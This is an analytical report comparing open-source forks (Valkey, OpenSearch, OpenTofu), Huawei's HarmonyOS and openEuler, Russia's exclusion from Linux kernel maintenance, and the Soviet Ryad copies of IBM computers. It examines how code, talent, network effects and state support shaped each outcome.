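Redis was different because outsiders did much of the development. In the year before the licence change, 12 regular contributors from other companies made 54% of the commits, while six Redis employees made 28%. In the six months after the change, none of the 12 made five or more commits. A few made one to three, probably to finish work they had already begun.

Many of them moved to Valkey. Of its 29 regular contributors in the first six months, 18 had worked on Redis. After a full year, 22 of 52 had, by Foster's 2026 count. The Redis veterans' share fell from 62% to 42% because newcomers joined, and the newcomers had experienced colleagues to learn from. No other fork in the study began with so much tacit knowledge of the code.

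Redis's employees made nearly as many commits in the first six months after the change as in the whole previous year, but Foster's figures imply that the project's total commit rate still fell by about 30%. The loss looks milder in *Community Erosion Post License Change* (Visser, 2025), which reports that nine of 24 contributors stopped and 13 did more than before. Those 24 include Redis's own staff, who account for much of the increase. Visser works for Percona, which sells support for Valkey.

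Employees of four Chinese companies, Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, made 41% of the commits by Valkey's regular contributors in its first six months, compared with 34% for Amazon's employees. However, the Chinese companies contributed only 13% of the lines added by all contributors. Valkey's strength came partly from Chinese and American companies working together against a single vendor, which a fork by a national rival could hardly repeat.

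RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that Valkey had slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months of the previous year. RedMonk, whose customers include Amazon, Google and Percona, considers this unusual because most forks decline soon after they start. Visser claims a wider lead, with Valkey receiving 80 pull requests a month in 2025 and Redis 42, but his Redis figure seems to be an average that includes 2024. His totals for 2025 alone are 865 for Valkey and 537 for Redis, a ratio of 1.6.

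AWS's *Valkey turns two* describes Valkey as the default at nearly every major cloud provider and reports more than 100 million downloads of its container image, a ready-to-run package. Redis had passed a billion such downloads before Valkey existed, but RedMonk warned in 2024 that such cumulative totals cannot be compared. Valkey's default status is better evidence of its reach, though it reflects the cloud companies' decisions as much as their customers' preferences. Amazon's caching service, for example, has used Valkey by default since 2024, according to cloudmagazin (2026).

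*Next Generation Cloud-native In-Memory Stores* (af Rosenschöld, Awaysheh and Awad, 2025) independently tested Valkey 8.0 and Redis 7.2 on the same machine. Valkey handled 15% to 32% more requests per second when half the requests wrote data, and 28% to 38% more when nearly all only read it. Valkey's developers had copied the Redis 7.2 generation, so the test shows how much they had improved the code, not whether they were ahead of current Redis. The gap looks smaller on newer versions. *Redis 8.0 vs. Valkey 8.1*, by Dragonfly, which competes with both, cites a test in which each handled between 730,000 and one million requests per second.

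Valkey 8.0 could replace Redis 7.2 with almost no changes to a customer's own programs. The two projects are becoming less interchangeable because Redis 8 includes functions that used to be separate add-ons, such as search, and Valkey's developers have had to write their own versions from scratch. Madelyn Olson, the Amazon engineer who started the fork, told The Stack that "our goal is not to match every feature of Redis" (*Valkey's now seeing 1m container pulls a week*). She would rather build for big cloud providers and telecoms companies.

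### What the original companies did next

Elastic first tried to shut Amazon out, and in August 2021 Slashdot's *ElasticSearch Keeps Fighting Open Source Fork by Amazon AWS* covered new steps to close off access to Elasticsearch. Three years later Elastic added an open-source licence, the AGPL, as an option. The AGPL requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service, including a cloud provider, to publish the modifications. Amazon gave OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation 18 days after Elastic announced the new option.

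Redis followed in May 2025, also choosing the AGPL, which it promises in *What is Valkey* to keep permanently. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis, had returned to the project and again became one of its main contributors. HashiCorp, now owned by IBM, has kept its restrictive licence.

The two reversals followed the forks, but the evidence doesn't show that the forks caused them. Elastic waited more than three years to reverse course, and its developer base grew by about half in that time. Redis had more reason to worry because it lost its outside contributors within months. Visser leaves open whether Valkey or Sanfilippo's own beliefs led Redis to change.

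Neither reversal ended the fork. Valkey's developers stayed with Valkey, and the licences make a merger awkward. Redis can legally copy Valkey's code because Valkey's permissive licence allows almost any use, but Valkey cannot include AGPL code from Redis and still offer the whole program under that licence.

### Code, network effects, talent and institutions

| | OpenSearch | OpenTofu | Valkey |
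|---|---|---|---|
| Code at the start | Complete copy | Complete copy | Complete copy |
| People with experience of the original | Nine, mostly Amazon staff | None of 31 regulars | 18 of 29 regulars |
| Main backers at launch | Amazon | Three small vendors | Amazon, Google, Oracle, Ericsson and others |
| Neutral foundation | After three years | From the start | From the start |
| Original's developer base afterwards | Grew | Grew slightly | Lost all regular outsiders |

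All three forks began with complete, working code, so their starting code cannot explain the differences between them. Two other competitors to Redis, which af Rosenschöld and colleagues tested alongside Valkey, are more useful for explaining those differences. KeyDB, a 2019 fork of Redis designed to use several processor cores at once, was 8% to 15% faster than Redis, but its development has slowed so much that the researchers hesitate to recommend it. The other, Garnet, shows that a rewrite can outperform a fork and still be harder to adopt. Microsoft wrote it from scratch, and it handled about twice as many requests as Redis, but it supports only 70% of Redis's commands and functions, so many customers would have to rewrite parts of their own programs.

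Network effects initially favour a compatible fork, because people can keep the tools and habits they developed for the original. Valkey benefited from this most. OpenSearch was also a close copy and had the largest cloud company behind it, but it barely reduced Elasticsearch's popularity in its first three years. RedMonk's explanation suggests that customers also consider which project other companies will still support years later. Amazon alone could not provide that assurance, but Valkey had several large backers within eight days.

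The number of developers who move to a fork is a reasonable measure of **talent**, and it fits Valkey well. But it would have predicted failure for OpenTofu, which had no experienced developers and has now lasted three years. Foster concludes that a fork can succeed with few or none of the original's contributors. Her cases suggest that this depends on the newcomers having experience running the software, as those at Amazon, Spacelift and env0 had done for paying customers. A group without that experience would start at a greater disadvantage.

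Foster argues that institutions matter because the two forks that began under a neutral foundation had contributors from a wider range of employers than Amazon's OpenSearch did. But three cases are very few, and the foundation may not be the cause. Redis had outside developers from about a dozen companies before the fork, so Valkey inherited much of its diversity. OpenTofu is better evidence because Terraform had almost no outside developers, but one company still wrote more than half of OpenTofu's code. Foster also works for CHAOSS, a Linux Foundation project that measures the health of open-source communities.

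None of the four factors explains why Elastic returned to an open licence while HashiCorp, which faced a fork from a foundation, did not. It is also unclear why nobody forked MongoDB. RedMonk suggests that Redis was easier to fork than some projects because it had many outside contributors, but Elasticsearch and Terraform had almost none and were still forked. The effect on the original companies' income is uncertain too. Foster cites an earlier RedMonk analysis that found no sign that changing the licence had helped or hurt companies' financial results.

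### The same computers and wealthy sponsors

Each of these forks ran on the same ordinary hardware as its original. Trail of Bits tested both search engines on rented AWS servers, and af Rosenschöld and colleagues gave each program two processor cores and eight gigabytes of memory. A company that switched from Redis to Valkey could keep its servers, unlike a Chinese company that has to move its AI software to Huawei's chips.

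Large cloud companies also paid for two of the three forks. Amazon alone supplied 40 of OpenSearch's regular contributors in the year to September 2024 and 13 of Valkey's first 29. These companies already owned the data centres and had the customers, and they needed the software to keep selling their services. Smaller sponsors were enough for OpenTofu, but it sends instructions to other companies' clouds, which takes very little computing power.

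A government could easily afford a few dozen engineers, but none of these forks had to produce any chips.

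## Forks made under sanctions

The United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, and the company launched two operating systems that year. HarmonyOS, its phone system, was a fork of Google's Android until 2024, when Huawei dropped the last of Android's code. It now accounts for more than a fifth of phone sales in China and hardly any elsewhere. openEuler, its server system, still uses the same Linux kernel as the rest of the world. Both had experienced engineers and a large home market from the start. Russian developers lost their posts in the Linux kernel project in 2024, and Russia announced a separate community, but what came of the plan is unclear.

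### From copying Android to replacing it

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which required American companies to get a licence to do business with it. Huawei could still use Android's open-source code. But Gmail, YouTube, Google Maps and the Play Store require a separate agreement with Google, and SlashGear explains that the listing stopped Huawei from making one. Those services made Android phones attractive to most of the world.

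Huawei unveiled HarmonyOS three months later and put it on televisions first. It said it had been working on the system since 2012. But according to TechCentral, Huawei remained committed to Android on its smartphones "for now, at least".

A test version for phones followed in December 2020. Huawei described it as its own system, but Ron Amadeo of the news site Ars Technica examined it and concluded that it was "essentially an Android fork" (quoted in OSnews). Android Authority's *Read this insane summary of how HUAWEI's Harmony OS is literally Android* (2021) summed up his findings as Android 10 with few changes. Huawei's marketing was misleading, but starting with a copy made sense because customers could keep their Android apps while Huawei's engineers wrote a replacement for the underlying system.

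Huawei released that replacement, HarmonyOS 5, in October 2024. Unlike earlier versions, which were forks, it is a rewrite. It has its own core, programming language and AI framework, and contains no code from Android or the Linux kernel, according to Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026). Android apps no longer work on it.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
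| From the blacklisting to phones with an Android-based HarmonyOS | May 2019 to June 2021 | 2 years 1 month |
| From those phones to a version without Android code | June 2021 to October 2024 | 3 years 4 months |
| From that version to 100 million devices | October 2024 to November 2026 | 2 years 1 month |

The whole sequence took seven and a half years. The first stage is weak evidence of how fast a company can fork Android, because Huawei kept using Android itself while it could. The second stage is a better guide to how long a rewrite takes, but it probably understates the time, because some of the work began well before 2021.

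Huawei also gave the system's basic code to the OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese counterpart to the Linux Foundation. OpenAtom publishes the code as OpenHarmony, and other organisations adapt it for their own equipment in sectors such as power, water management and manufacturing. Huawei counted more than 9,200 contributors and 70 customised versions in September 2025, and Xinhua reported 14,000 and 120 in November 2026. The big Chinese phone makers Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo still sell Android phones, so HarmonyOS has the same weakness in phones that OpenSearch had in its early years, when Amazon's main competitors did not take part.

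### How far to trust the growth figures

Nearly all the figures for HarmonyOS's growth come from Huawei, including every number in this table.

| Date | Devices | Apps |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | | 15,000 native apps and services |
| June 2025 | | 30,000 apps |
| September 2025 | 17 million on HarmonyOS 5 | |
| March 2026 | 45 million on HarmonyOS 5 and 6 | 75,000 apps and services |
| August 2026 | 80 million on HarmonyOS 6 | 100,000 native apps |
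| November 2026 | 100 million on HarmonyOS 5, 6 and 7 | 460,000 apps and services |

The app counts do not form a consistent series. In an August 2026 speech, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said there were more than 100,000 native apps, written for HarmonyOS, and more than 400,000 apps available on HarmonyOS phones (TechNode, 2026). The larger figure probably includes small services that run without installation. But *从“可用”到“好用”,鸿蒙政企应用筑牢自主可控基石* (Zhe Zhi, 2026) gives a March figure of only 75,000, which also includes services. A more than fivefold rise between the two counts seems unlikely unless Huawei changed its way of counting. The figure for native apps is safer to use.

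The device counts are easier to interpret. Xinhua's 100 million covers phones, tablets and computers. An outside tracker, Qimiao Toolbox, estimated the same total a week before Huawei announced it (TechNode, *Huawei's native HarmonyOS tops 100 million installations, third-party tracker estimates*, 2026), but this is weak confirmation because the tracker derives its estimate from Huawei's own app store. Some published totals are much larger, such as the one billion devices in *Huawei Is Betting on the Future with HarmonyOS* (Sacks, 2026), but these include household gadgets and presumably the older Android-based versions.

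Most of the growth probably came from people who already owned Huawei phones. Pandaily's *Huawei Launches “Tiangong Plan,” Pledging About $140 Million to Accelerate HarmonyOS-AI Ecosystem* (2025) reported 17 million devices in September 2025, so the total rose almost sixfold in 14 months. Huawei's share of new phone sales rose by only about a third over roughly the same period, but the company could make up the difference by updating phones it had already sold. Gizchina's *HarmonyOS Hits 100 Million, but the Next Goal Is Harder* (2026) also guesses that most of the first 100 million came from loyal customers. A phone maker can move millions of users with an update, while the developer of an independent fork, such as OpenTofu, has to persuade them to switch one at a time.

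### Strong in China, nearly absent abroad

Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives an outside measure, each system's share of the phones sold in China every quarter:

| Quarter | HarmonyOS | Apple's iOS | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| April to June 2025 | 17% | 16% | 66% |
| October to December 2025 | 16% | 22% | 61% |
| April to June 2026 | 24% | 18% | 58% |
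| July to September 2026 | 22% | 18% | 60% |

HarmonyOS had 17% of phone sales in the last full quarter before Huawei dropped Android, and again in mid-2025. *Huawei's homegrown mobile OS is proving so successful* (Lim, 2024) reported the same share for early 2024. So losing Android apps did not drive many buyers away, and the new system did not attract many either. The comparison is imperfect because Counterpoint's figures also include phones running the older, Android-based versions of HarmonyOS, which Huawei replaced gradually.

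Prices probably explain more of the 2026 rise than software does. A shortage of memory chips pushed up costs across the industry. IDC (2026) found that Huawei and Apple held prices steady while most Android phone makers raised theirs, and that both companies' sales grew by at least a fifth. Counterpoint attributes some of Huawei's advantage to local component suppliers. Huawei raised its own prices in September 2026, so the next few quarters will show whether its new customers came for the system or the price.

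The share of sales is also larger than the share of phones in use. A Chinese technology blogger quoted by Gizchina calculated that 100 million devices would equal about 7.8% of China's 1.28 billion active mobile users. The true share is somewhat lower, since the 100 million includes tablets and computers.

Outside China, Huawei's phones still run EMUI, which is based on Android, and Gizchina found no confirmed date for a change. Nearly all of HarmonyOS's 5% share of worldwide phone sales therefore comes from China. mobiFlip's *Huawei feiert großen Software-Meilenstein* (2026) reports Huawei's figure of 460,000 apps in its store but only 17,000 outside China. According to mobiFlip, most of those 17,000 are poor and Instagram is missing. Sacks similarly argues that few people in Europe or the Middle East would buy a phone without WhatsApp. In the *Narrative* accompanying its forecast to 2029,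 TechInsights expects HarmonyOS phones to stay within mainland China.

Huawei has tried to get round this by signing up popular foreign services one by one, including the South-East Asian ride-hailing company Grab and the airline Emirates. Sacks sees AI agents as another possible solution. If an assistant can book a flight by dealing with the airline in the background, the choice of apps may matter less. HarmonyOS 6 includes a framework for agents that work across several apps. But agents still need the cooperation of the services behind those apps, and Sacks expects Huawei to still need popular apps for the foreseeable future.

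American politicians are a further obstacle. In June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) demanded information from the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source organisation, about its involvement with HarmonyOS. The committee's leaders also urged the government to warn allies about the system. A lack of apps is probably a bigger obstacle, since Huawei has not offered HarmonyOS phones even in countries that buy plenty of Chinese technology.

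### openEuler

openEuler is a Linux distribution, a ready-to-install package that combines the Linux kernel with thousands of other programs. Huawei developed it from CentOS Linux, a free version of the commercial system sold by the American company Red Hat, and opened its code to outside developers in 2019. The OpenAtom Foundation, which also hosts OpenHarmony, is now its home.

The openEuler press release *Empowering AI Acceleration* (November 2025) forecast that the project would pass 16 million installations by the end of that year. It is unclear whether it did. The project's bulletin for June 2026 reports 7.25 million users, more than 28,000 developers and 2,167 member organisations. The installation and user figures could both be right, because one company may run openEuler on thousands of servers, but neither has been independently verified.

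Intel, AMD and the British chip designer Arm are all members. They sell or license server processors in China, so they need their chips to work well with the operating systems that Chinese customers choose. AMD says it has fully adapted its server processors to openEuler. American chipmakers now help support a system started by a company under American sanctions. That support would have been much harder to arrange for a proprietary product.

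openEuler relies on the shared Linux kernel far more than HarmonyOS now relies on any foreign project. Its June 2026 release uses version 6.6, which the Linux kernel's developers published in October 2023. Server systems often stay on an older version for stability, but they then need somebody to adapt later security fixes to it. openEuler published 275 security notices that month and fixed 129 vulnerabilities, 16 of them critical. To keep up, the project has built an AI agent that works out which of its versions a fix affects, applies it, resolves conflicts with openEuler's own changes and submits the result for review. openEuler (2026) reports that the agent has contributed to more than 250 accepted changes to its copy of the Linux kernel.

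This arrangement takes little work and leaves openEuler's developers free to improve support for Huawei's hardware. The June release improves support for the large clusters in which Huawei links its AI chips, and the same bulletin explains how to run GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on Ascend chips with vLLM. OpenSearch and Elasticsearch share Lucene in much the same way. But openEuler would have far more to maintain if it lost access to upstream fixes or wanted to diverge from upstream.

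openEuler also had an easier start than HarmonyOS. Most server software runs on any Linux distribution with minor changes, and an administrator who knows CentOS can learn openEuler quickly. Red Hat helped by accident when it ended CentOS Linux in stages between 2021 and 2024, which forced its users to choose a new system anyway. Some of openEuler's growth would probably have happened without sanctions.

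An earlier Chinese attempt, a domestic Linux distribution launched in 1999, failed to replace American systems on a large scale but attracted the country's first generation of open-source enthusiasts, according to *Open code, closed system*, an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. Free code had been available for two decades when openEuler arrived, but by then China also had companies like Huawei with many experienced engineers, and a government that wanted Western systems out of its offices.

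### Russia and the Linux kernel

A country can lose official roles in an open-source project and still keep all the code, as Russia's dispute with the Linux kernel project shows. In October 2024 the project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers, the people who review and accept changes to particular parts of the kernel. It cited unspecified compliance requirements, and senior developers later linked the decision to sanctions. The kernel's licence did not change, so Russian companies could still copy, modify and use it.

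Russia's digital ministry responded with a plan to build a separate Linux community with other willing countries. That community would have to review changes to the Linux kernel and find and fix security holes itself, or keep importing this work from the original project. Thousands of people contribute to the kernel, many as employees of large foreign companies, and a few excluded maintainers could not replace them. It is unclear whether the plan led to any lasting organisation.

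Russia shared one of Huawei's advantages, a government willing to use domestic software. OSW notes that Russia had already installed its own Linux distribution in sensitive state systems and that China drew on this experience. But a distribution is mostly a selection of other people's work, and a country can maintain one without having enough engineers to maintain the Linux kernel by itself. Huawei needed kernel engineers to rewrite HarmonyOS, and it already employed them.

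OSW expects Chinese developers to lose influence as well, because open-source programmers increasingly mistrust both countries. That has not happened throughout the AI stack, since Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon have new seats on the PyTorch Foundation board. If the United States imposed similar restrictions on Chinese developers, openEuler could keep using the Linux kernel, but its engineers would find it harder to get changes for Chinese hardware into the shared version.

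### Captive markets in place of network effects

Network effects usually make a new phone operating system fail, because people won't buy a phone without apps and developers won't write apps for a phone that nobody owns. Huawei avoided this in China because its customers there already lived without most of what the blacklisting took away. China blocks Google, as Sacks explains, so phone makers there already supplied their own app stores and services. Losing the Play Store therefore didn't make Huawei's phones worse than other Chinese phones in China, but it made them much worse than Samsung's in countries where Google is available.

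In New Zealand, Huawei's share of phone sales fell from a peak of nearly 25% to about 5% by early 2021. The technology journalist Bill Bennett blames the loss of Google's services. That cannot be the only cause, because sanctions also cut Huawei off from foreign components, which would have hurt its sales everywhere. But with much the same software in both markets, Huawei lost most of its customers in New Zealand and later recovered in the other, most likely because people there depended less on Google.

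Calling the Chinese market "captive" is a slight exaggeration, because customers there can buy an iPhone or a Xiaomi Android phone, and many do. HarmonyOS fell behind iOS again in the last quarter of 2025, after Apple released the iPhone 17, according to The Star's *Huawei’s HarmonyOS on more than 55m phones* (2026). The market protected Huawei from the disadvantage of lacking Google's services, but not from competition in general.

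Huawei also benefited because Chinese phone users rely on relatively few apps. HarmonyOS had about 15,000 native apps and services at launch, against more than a million apps in Apple's and Google's stores, according to ABI Research's *Huawei’s HarmonyOS NEXT Platform Needs to Develop Its Value Proposition*. But Caixin Global (2025) reported a Huawei estimate that 5,000 apps cover 99.9% of common use. If that is roughly right, Huawei had to win over a few thousand companies, most of which already had millions of customers with Huawei phones.

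The most important app for HarmonyOS was WeChat, which more than a billion people use for messages and payments. Its owner, Tencent, began a HarmonyOS version in March 2024 and released it in January 2025, over two months after HarmonyOS 5. TechNode (2025) reported that the developers wrote it from scratch. Ten months is a long time for one of China's richest technology companies to spend on an app, and many smaller developers could not have justified the expense without a large group of users waiting. Huawei similarly has to persuade AI developers to adopt CANN, its counterpart to CUDA.

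Subsidies to developers seem to have mattered less than the home market. In September 2019 Huawei offered $1.5 billion over five years to people who would write software for its platforms, The Star (2019) reported. It planned to spend about 80% of an earlier $1 billion fund outside China, according to TechCentral. Yet its app selection remained thinner abroad than in China. It is unclear how much Huawei actually paid out, but if money alone could attract developers, the results abroad should have been better. A newer programme for AI apps is worth 1 billion yuan ($140 million), less than 1% of the 121 billion yuan that Huawei spent on research and development across all its businesses in the first half of 2026.

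Local government did more to fill particular gaps. In March 2024 Shenzhen, where Huawei is based, published a plan to spread native HarmonyOS apps through government services, health care, banking, education and transport. Shenzhen Daily's *City releases action plan to boost HarmonyOS native apps* (2024) lists office space, training and finance among the measures. According to the South China Morning Post, the city wanted its companies to produce 10% of mainland China's HarmonyOS apps by the end of that year. Gizmochina reports that the city also planned to reward software firms, certify more than 1,000 of them and help state-owned enterprises release apps. A city can ensure that its own tax or hospital app exists, even if no developer would have written one for profit.

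State purchasing probably matters less for phones, which people mostly buy for themselves, than for office computers and servers. The desktop version of HarmonyOS has passed a security evaluation that Zhang (2026), writing for a state-run news site, describes as the first hurdle for government and corporate buyers. OSW reports that the government began replacing Western systems in server infrastructure first. openEuler's main users include telecoms, finance and energy, sectors in which the Chinese state owns many of the largest companies, and a subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Unicom hosted its technical committee in June 2026. According to Shen's *Huawei’s Android and Linux alternatives get boost from Shenzhen*, an earlier Shenzhen plan promoted both HarmonyOS and EulerOS, the Huawei product behind openEuler. This suggests that official demand helped openEuler considerably, but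 the project publishes only its total number of installations, so outsiders can't tell how many belong to the state.

This support would have been of little use without engineers. Huawei says it had been working on an operating system for seven years when it was blacklisted, and it could keep paying its engineers for the five more years it took to produce a version free of Android. Sacks argues that the sanctions fuelled the company's drive for self-sufficiency. They clearly gave Huawei a stronger reason to finish the operating system, but it already had a team working on one.

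Huawei also needed phones to sell. Its smartphone sales surged after August 2023, when it released the Mate 60 with a chip made in China, and Lim attributes much of the company's comeback to such hardware. HarmonyOS was still based on Android at the time and remained so for another 14 months.

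## Governments that tried to reproduce a company's platform

Huawei started HarmonyOS from code that Google lets anyone copy, but the Soviet bloc and France each wanted a platform that its American maker had not made available to copy. The Soviet bloc's imitations of IBM's large computers reached customers seven to eight years after the originals. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, has used Palantir's data-analysis software since 2016. It picked a French replacement in June 2026, but the switch will probably take several more years.

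### IBM's design in Soviet computers

IBM announced its System/360 family in 1964. The computers in the family differed in power but shared an architecture, including the instructions programs could use and the format of their data, so a program written for one model could run on another. Soviet factories at the time were making or preparing to make about a dozen kinds of computer, most of which could not run each other's programs. Customers often altered their machines, so even two of the same model could be incompatible.

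Soviet planners decided to build their own family of computers with IBM's architecture, which would let them use IBM's software too. They named it the Unified System, or ES, and Western analysts usually called it Ryad, from the Russian for "row". Davis and Goodman (1978) described it in *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* as "effectively a reverse engineering" of System/360. They considered it backward by Western and Japanese standards but of great importance to the bloc.

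Accounts of when the planners made this decision differ by more than five years. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked it in about 1964, while the official history gave December 1969. In *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, Victor Przhijalkovskiy, the programme's chief designer from 1977 to 1990, dates the first formal resolution to 27 January 1967. Serial production began in late 1972, so the bloc took three, six or eight years to reach it, depending on the starting date. The 1967 date seems the most sensible because the first outline design followed within months.

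The programme was enormous. Its chairman spoke of 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 other workers at 70 plants in six countries.

Much of the copying was lawful. As Przhijalkovskiy points out, nobody could patent an architecture, only particular ways of building it, and IBM itself supplied much of the information about its software. But Western countries restricted computer exports to the bloc, so the Soviet Union and East Germany obtained System/360 machines secretly. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) followed the results closely. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concluded that IBM's documents had helped the Soviet bloc more than the captured hardware did. It also examined which parts of IBM's system the engineers could reuse:

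| Part | What the bloc took from the West | What its engineers had to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | IBM's instructions and data formats | The detailed design, because their chips differed from IBM's |
| Microprograms, the built-in code that carries out each instruction | The general method | All the code, for each of the first Soviet models |
| Operating systems | All the major features, including messages in English | Extensive adaptation and testing |
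| Chips | Circuit designs from Texas Instruments | Parts of the circuits, after production problems |
| Customer support | Very little | Maintenance, documentation and training |

Microprograms were tied to one kind of hardware, much like the kernels in today's AI software, so Soviet engineers could study IBM's versions but had to write their own. The CIA suspected that they had first tried to reuse IBM's code in the ES-1020, one of the smallest models, and this may be why the first machines failed.

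The operating systems were a bigger disappointment. Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to duplicate them as IBM had taken to write them, and some Soviet operators needed English dictionaries to use the copies.

### Fewer and slower machines than planned

In 1971 a Soviet planning official hinted that 12,000 to 15,000 Ryad computers would be available during the five-year plan that ended in 1975. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) estimated that the whole bloc had made about 1,700. The real figure was probably lower, because the CIA put Soviet output alone at 1,370, while the production table that Przhijalkovskiy later published lists only 1,025 Soviet and Bulgarian machines for the same years.

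The machines also fell short of their original specifications:

| Model | Planned speed (thousand operations per second) | Actual speed | Planned memory (thousand characters) | Usual memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1010 (Hungary) | 10 | 5–7 | 64 | 16 |
| ES-1020 (Soviet Union and Bulgaria) | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
| ES-1030 (Soviet Union) | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
| ES-1040 (East Germany) | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

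Every Ryad model had a quarter of the planned memory. This also hurt compatibility, because many IBM programs needed more.

Users of the Soviet models complained of overheating parts and frequent breakdowns, especially in the disk drives, which were sensitive to dust and temperature changes. The CIA gave no failure rates, but its figures on daily use suggest the problems were serious. Soviet computers ran for 11 to 12 hours a day, while Western operators considered 16 to 18 the minimum for economic use, and each needed two and a half to three times as many staff. A simple count of machines would therefore have overstated how much useful computing the Soviet Union had.

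Output did improve. The Soviet Union and Bulgaria made 5,195 machines between 1976 and 1980, and 16,919 in total by the programme's end in the 1990s. By comparison, 3,906 machines were made in the Minsk family, the most common earlier Soviet line.

### Why plans and machines were not enough

The designers of the ES-1050, a large Soviet computer, mounted its chips on circuit boards with 12 layers. Western publications had praised multilayer boards, but American engineers had since found that each extra layer made a board harder to manufacture without faults, and they typically used no more than four for similar circuits. The CIA thought the Soviet designers might have read the earlier praise but missed this change of opinion. Some ES-1050s barely worked, or did not work at all, for long periods after installation, though the boards may not have been the only cause, because the chips also ran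 extremely hot.

Tacit knowledge was a similar obstacle in software. Soviet specialists published detailed studies of IBM's programs within a year or two of their release. But the CIA argued that the skills needed to combine and test large systems were hard to learn from reading, and that Soviet programmers did not fully understand why IBM had structured its operating systems the way it did. The programmers translated the software successfully but added no significant improvements. Talented young programmers also found the translation work tedious, which hurt morale.

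Even a complete factory could produce far less than it was designed to. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a plant in Yerevan, Armenia, for making plated-wire memory, along with extensive documentation. The company stopped making that kind of memory itself the same year. According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), the plant could in theory make 120 million bits of memory a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of its rated output. The CIA reported that the cause was poor-quality Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment, so the plant fell short mainly because of its supplies rather than a lack of know-how.

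East Germany did much better than its allies. Its engineers took IBM equipment apart and measured and analysed the pieces. They needed at least 7,000 person-years of scientific and engineering work to reach production prototypes of the ES-1040. An American manufacturer examined the finished machine and reportedly found it highly reliable. It could also run an unmodified IBM operating system. Hungarians tried and failed to run an IBM program on the Soviet-designed ES-1020.

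The CIA attributed East Germany's success with IBM's design to its close cooperation with West German manufacturers, a likely source of tacit knowledge. But East Germany also had better access to Western components, and its computer industry was already good at precise manufacturing, so the comparison can't show how much each advantage contributed.

Production volume also mattered. American chipmakers told the CIA that very large production runs had quickly shown them which steps caused most of their defects. Soviet factories made perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth as many microprocessors as non-Communist countries did, so they had fewer chances to find such faults.

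### Whether copying saved time

In 1969 the programme's leaders argued mainly over which foreign design to copy. Bashir Rameev, the deputy chief designer responsible for software, wanted to switch from IBM's architecture to one that the American company RCA had licensed to ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany. Soviet engineers already had some of those computers, and the European companies were willing to help. His opponents replied that IBM's architecture was almost a world standard and had far more software, which they expected to obtain despite the embargo. They also didn't want to lose the large amount of paperwork they had already finished. In December 1969 the programme's leaders decided to keep IBM's architecture, and Rameev left.

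Rameev's plan would have given Soviet engineers teachers as well as documents, but the bloc's other licensing deals had mixed results. Poland built a successful line of computers under a British licence. Hungary's ES-1010, which used a licensed French design, missed its planned speed by more than any other model.

Supporters of copying had a good case on software. In 1969, the academician who had led the 1967 commission warned that the Soviet Union's stock of programs was at about the level of America's in 1960. The CIA agreed in 1985 that adopting a proven commercial system had been low-risk and had spared the bloc most of the cost of developing software. This is hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier finding that duplicating IBM's operating systems took as long as writing them. Both could be true if most of the savings came from the huge supply of application programs.

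The argument against copying IBM is that it left Soviet engineers able only to follow IBM's designs. In 1980 the CIA predicted that the Soviets would still need to remain compatible with IBM and that their lag would grow. It put the lag at about seven years in the mid-1970s and expected Soviet users in the late 1980s to have machines like the West's from the early 1970s. This forecast was probably a little too pessimistic, because the most common Soviet model of 1986 to 1990, the ES-1036, belonged to a generation that the CIA believed was following IBM designs from the late 1970s.

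The delay, measured by first deliveries, was seven to eight years for both the first and second generations of Ryad. The CIA added about four years to account for quantity, quality and value for money. Przhijalkovskiy confirms that the gap then widened. IBM and its competitors had customised large-scale chips in their biggest computers by 1984, but the first Soviet model with experimental versions of such chips appeared in 1988, and the factory chosen to produce that model refused to make it.

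Copying was probably not the main cause of the delay, because products that the Soviet Union designed more independently were late too. The Elbrus computers borrowed some ideas from the American company Burroughs but were not direct copies. The CIA did not expect an Elbrus supercomputer before 1985, nine years after the first commercial American one. Soviet disk drives were about a decade behind. Poor components held back all these projects, and a mainframe designed entirely in the Soviet Union would have needed the same components and could not have run IBM's software.

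Compatibility also made it easy for customers to leave. After the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,500 users replaced their ES computers with cheap second-hand IBM machines, according to Przhijalkovskiy, and two Russian companies helped transfer the old software. A copy that runs the original's programs benefits from its network effect only while customers cannot easily get the original.

### France and Palantir

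Palantir's software combines large amounts of data from different sources so that analysts can search for connections. The DGSI began using it in 2016, when France faced a severe terrorist threat. The agency told AFP that it had consulted French suppliers first, but that no other product on the market met its needs (Malay Mail, 2025).

The French armed forces were meanwhile building a platform of their own, ARTEMIS.IA, to analyse data from military equipment and other sources.

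| Date | Domestic intelligence | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The DGSI starts using Palantir | |
| 2017 | | Work on ARTEMIS begins |
| 2019 | First renewal of the Palantir contract | Thales and Sopra Steria win the second phase |
| 2021 | | Thales and Atos form a joint company, Athea, to develop the platform |
| 2022 | Second renewal | The procurement agency orders the full platform |
| December 2025 | Third renewal, for three years | |
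| June 2026 | The DGSI chooses ChapsVision, a French company | |

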